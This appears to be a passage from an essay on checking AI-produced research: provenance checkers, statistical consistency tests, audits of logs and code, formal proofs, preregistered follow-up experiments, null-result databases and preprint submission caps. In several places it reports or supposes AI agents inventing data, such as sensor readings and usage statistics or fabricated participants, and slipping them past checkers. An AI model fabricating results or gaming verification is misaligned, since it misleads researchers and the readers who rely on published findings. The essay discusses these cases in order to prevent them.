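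Preventing misplaced numbers may be easier than detecting them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from the result files, with descriptive names, instead of retyping them. This would have prevented most of the misplaced numbers they found.

### Records that lead back to people

The checker can't distinguish simulated results from observed ones. If an agent simulates 200 students and saves an effect of 0.12 in a results file under a clear name, the checker will correctly certify the 0.12 in the agent's paper, because the number does come from that file. An agent could also invent a number, write it into a results file and then report it. For a study of people, a check has to trace each result past the results file to the individual answers and to evidence that somebody gave them.

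Older tools that test whether published statistics are possible can also miss invented data. The GRIM test checks averages against the number of participants. If 20 students rate their calmness in whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.48 is impossible. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a run on roughly 250,000 p-values that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. These tools catch careless errors and careless inventions, but an average correctly calculated from 20 invented ratings will pass.

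Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit logs and code for any paper that an AI system produced. The evidence for this is good, since a language model detected faults much better when it had the logs and code. The logs mostly helped it detect selective choices of data, measures and results, while the code helped it detect programs that did not do what the paper described. But the audited faults were methodological, and a quarter of the model's verdicts were still wrong.

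Auditing every submission would also take a lot of storage and computing time. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to run their checker on all 135 papers from *Into the Unknown*, 16 sets of files exceeded their 10-gigabyte storage limit, 15 took too long to process, and two failed for other reasons. Data from people raise privacy problems, and journals have to keep unpublished manuscripts confidential. According to RheumNow's summary, JAMA's updated guidance forbids reviewers to enter manuscripts into outside AI platforms, so a journal with a similar rule would have to provide its own auditing model.

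An auditor can trace every number in a paper to a dataset without learning whether the patients in it existed. Kovac reports that Adrian Barnett, who studies research integrity at QUT in Australia, found 135 published papers that used three doubtful patient datasets from Kaggle, a website where anyone can share data. Barnett says many journals and researchers never asked questions about the data.

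The biologist Avasthi (2026) argues that honest researchers produce raw data, code and version histories anyway, while faking these records for many papers is much harder. That was probably truer before language models, because agents have already invented sensor readings and usage statistics when the real ones were missing. Records are more convincing when someone other than the author holds them. For the mindfulness study, such records could be the university's exam marks or a recruitment company's list of the participants it paid.

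### Why mathematics is different

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, whoever wrote it. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, nobody needs to trust the language model that wrote it or read its logs to see how it found the argument. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means, but that usually takes much less work than checking the proof.

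A proof checker can't determine whether breathing exercises raise quiz scores, because the answer depends on students and doesn't follow from definitions. A computer can verify the arithmetic in an analysis, or prove that a composed estimate stays within a certain error if effects change smoothly enough, but it can't prove that they do. If a language model produced a thousand correct proofs and a thousand predicted treatment effects, a reader could rely on the proofs as soon as they were checked, but would have to wait for experiments to learn which predictions were right.

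### Running a bridge experiment

A fair test of a bridge experiment must allow a result that contradicts it. Suppose a model proposes that a five-minute breathing exercise before a graded quiz helps first-generation students. The researcher first searches the literature to see whether anyone has already run the experiment.

Next, the researcher has to add what the proposal leaves out. The bridge gives only a direction, so the plan should state how large an effect would matter, say 0.2 standard deviations, along with the number of students, the outcome, the reasons for excluding anyone and the analysis. Preregistration means depositing this plan in a public registry before collecting any data. Without preregistration, a researcher who finds nothing in the quiz scores could switch to anxiety ratings, or drop the students who arrived late, and report the bridge as confirmed.

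A random draw then assigns 390 students to the breathing exercise and 390 to five minutes of sitting quietly, so both groups have a break of the same length. Whoever marks the quizzes doesn't know which group a student was in. With groups this size, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations on either side of the observed effect, so the researcher can write down in advance what each result would mean.

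| Observed effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above 0.14 | The exercise helps |
| 0.06 to 0.14 | Undecided: the interval includes both no effect and 0.2 |
| −0.14 to 0.06 | Any benefit is smaller than 0.2 |
| Below −0.14 | The exercise does harm, and the bridge has the wrong direction |

The experiment has an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of 0.2 if the exercise does nothing, and the same chance of ruling out no effect if the true effect is 0.2. A study with 30 students in each group could do neither, because its interval would extend about 0.5 on either side of the estimate and include nearly any predicted effect.

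This tests the proposal but not the pipeline that produced it. ExAtlas proposes a bridge because its result should help to estimate the target, and a researcher can also test whether it does. In the earlier example, the estimate for the target was 0.1 plus two-thirds of D's effect, so if D's observed effect is 0.15, the estimate is 0.2. The researcher registers this number and then runs the target, the mindfulness break, with another 780 students. If the older experiments B and C each have a standard error of 0.10, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 0.17 between the estimate and the observed effect. A larger difference would be evidence that the effects don't change smoothly between these experiments, or that the descriptions missed something important.

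The two experiments together need 1,560 students, which is a lot for one link in a map.

Preregistration shows that the plan came before the data, but not that the data are real, since an agent could register a plan and then make up data from 780 students.

### Keeping the null results

A null result for the breathing exercise is useful only if the next pipeline can find it. Chauhan proposes machine-readable databases of null results and failed replications, with fields for the hypothesis, procedure, outcome, effect size, confidence interval, preregistration and provenance.

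Adding 50 correct null results about other hypotheses to the earlier archive of 100 findings would reduce the share presented as positive from 92% to 61% and the true share from 36% to 24%. The gap between them would shrink from 56 to 37 percentage points, but the original 92 positive claims would be no more reliable. The database helps most when it has null results for the same hypotheses, so that a search for ego depletion, for example, returns the failed replication along with the early successes.

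ExAtlas would also need some changes to use such a database. Its education archive, which has only significant findings, probably overstates what an ordinary programme achieves. Adding null results would correct for this, but a system that uses only the direction of an effect would count 0.01 as positive. The archive would need to store a confidence interval with each effect, and the system would need a category for "no clear effect".

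A null-result database needs the same protection against generated findings as any other archive. A language model can invent a failed experiment as easily as a successful one, and a false null result might stop people from testing a treatment that works. Researchers get little credit for submitting null results, so the database could fill slowly unless funders or journals required submission.

### Limits on submissions

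Preprint servers have mostly responded to AI by trying to reduce the number of papers their volunteers have to check. In Boboris (2026), *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv announced that from 1 October nobody could submit more than two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had almost doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter led to nearly 9,000 support requests.

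Submissions to arXiv rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month isn't enough to judge the author cap, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The total may also be the wrong measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors take up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers (quoted in Gault, 2026). The cap could therefore reduce the moderators' work even if submissions keep growing, but arXiv would need to publish workload figures to show this.

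The submission limit is easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same. The limit also doesn't test whether a result is real, so an author who invents one experiment a month never reaches it.

Another arXiv rule does target invented material. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a one-year suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv requires indisputable evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. An author who deletes the note but keeps the made-up numbers leaves no such evidence. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) also doubts that arXiv's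 staff can enforce its rules on so many papers.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, had a stricter rule for about three months from November 2025, when it stopped accepting most papers about AI. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators while the server wrote a policy. It turned away papers that tested AI models, which may have included careful comparisons of simulated participants with real ones. Such comparisons show how far simulated results can be trusted.

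Rules like these hurt honest researchers the most, because dishonest ones can work around them. Avasthi, who discloses using Claude to organise the argument, gives the examples of a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Papers that arXiv rejects also count towards the limit, which discourages authors from submitting anything unusual. The limit also discourages researchers from sharing null results, which the literature needs more of. A report that one breathing exercise did not raise one set of quiz scores is by nature the kind of thin, narrow paper that arXiv complains about.

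Avasthi would prefer servers to process papers faster when their claims link to data and code that anyone can inspect, and to look more closely at the rest. This seems fairer than a limit on everyone, as long as the servers don't treat the linked files as proof of the claims. It would still favour researchers with public data over those who study patients or schoolchildren and can't share their records.

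Archives can avoid much of the work of checking by matching each check to how they use the entry. A bridge experiment labeled as a proposal needs very little checking, since at worst it wastes a researcher's time. An effect that will count toward an estimate should come with its data, or with confirmation from someone who has seen the data. A researcher who can't provide either can still list the study in the archive, but it gets no weight in estimates until someone has checked it.
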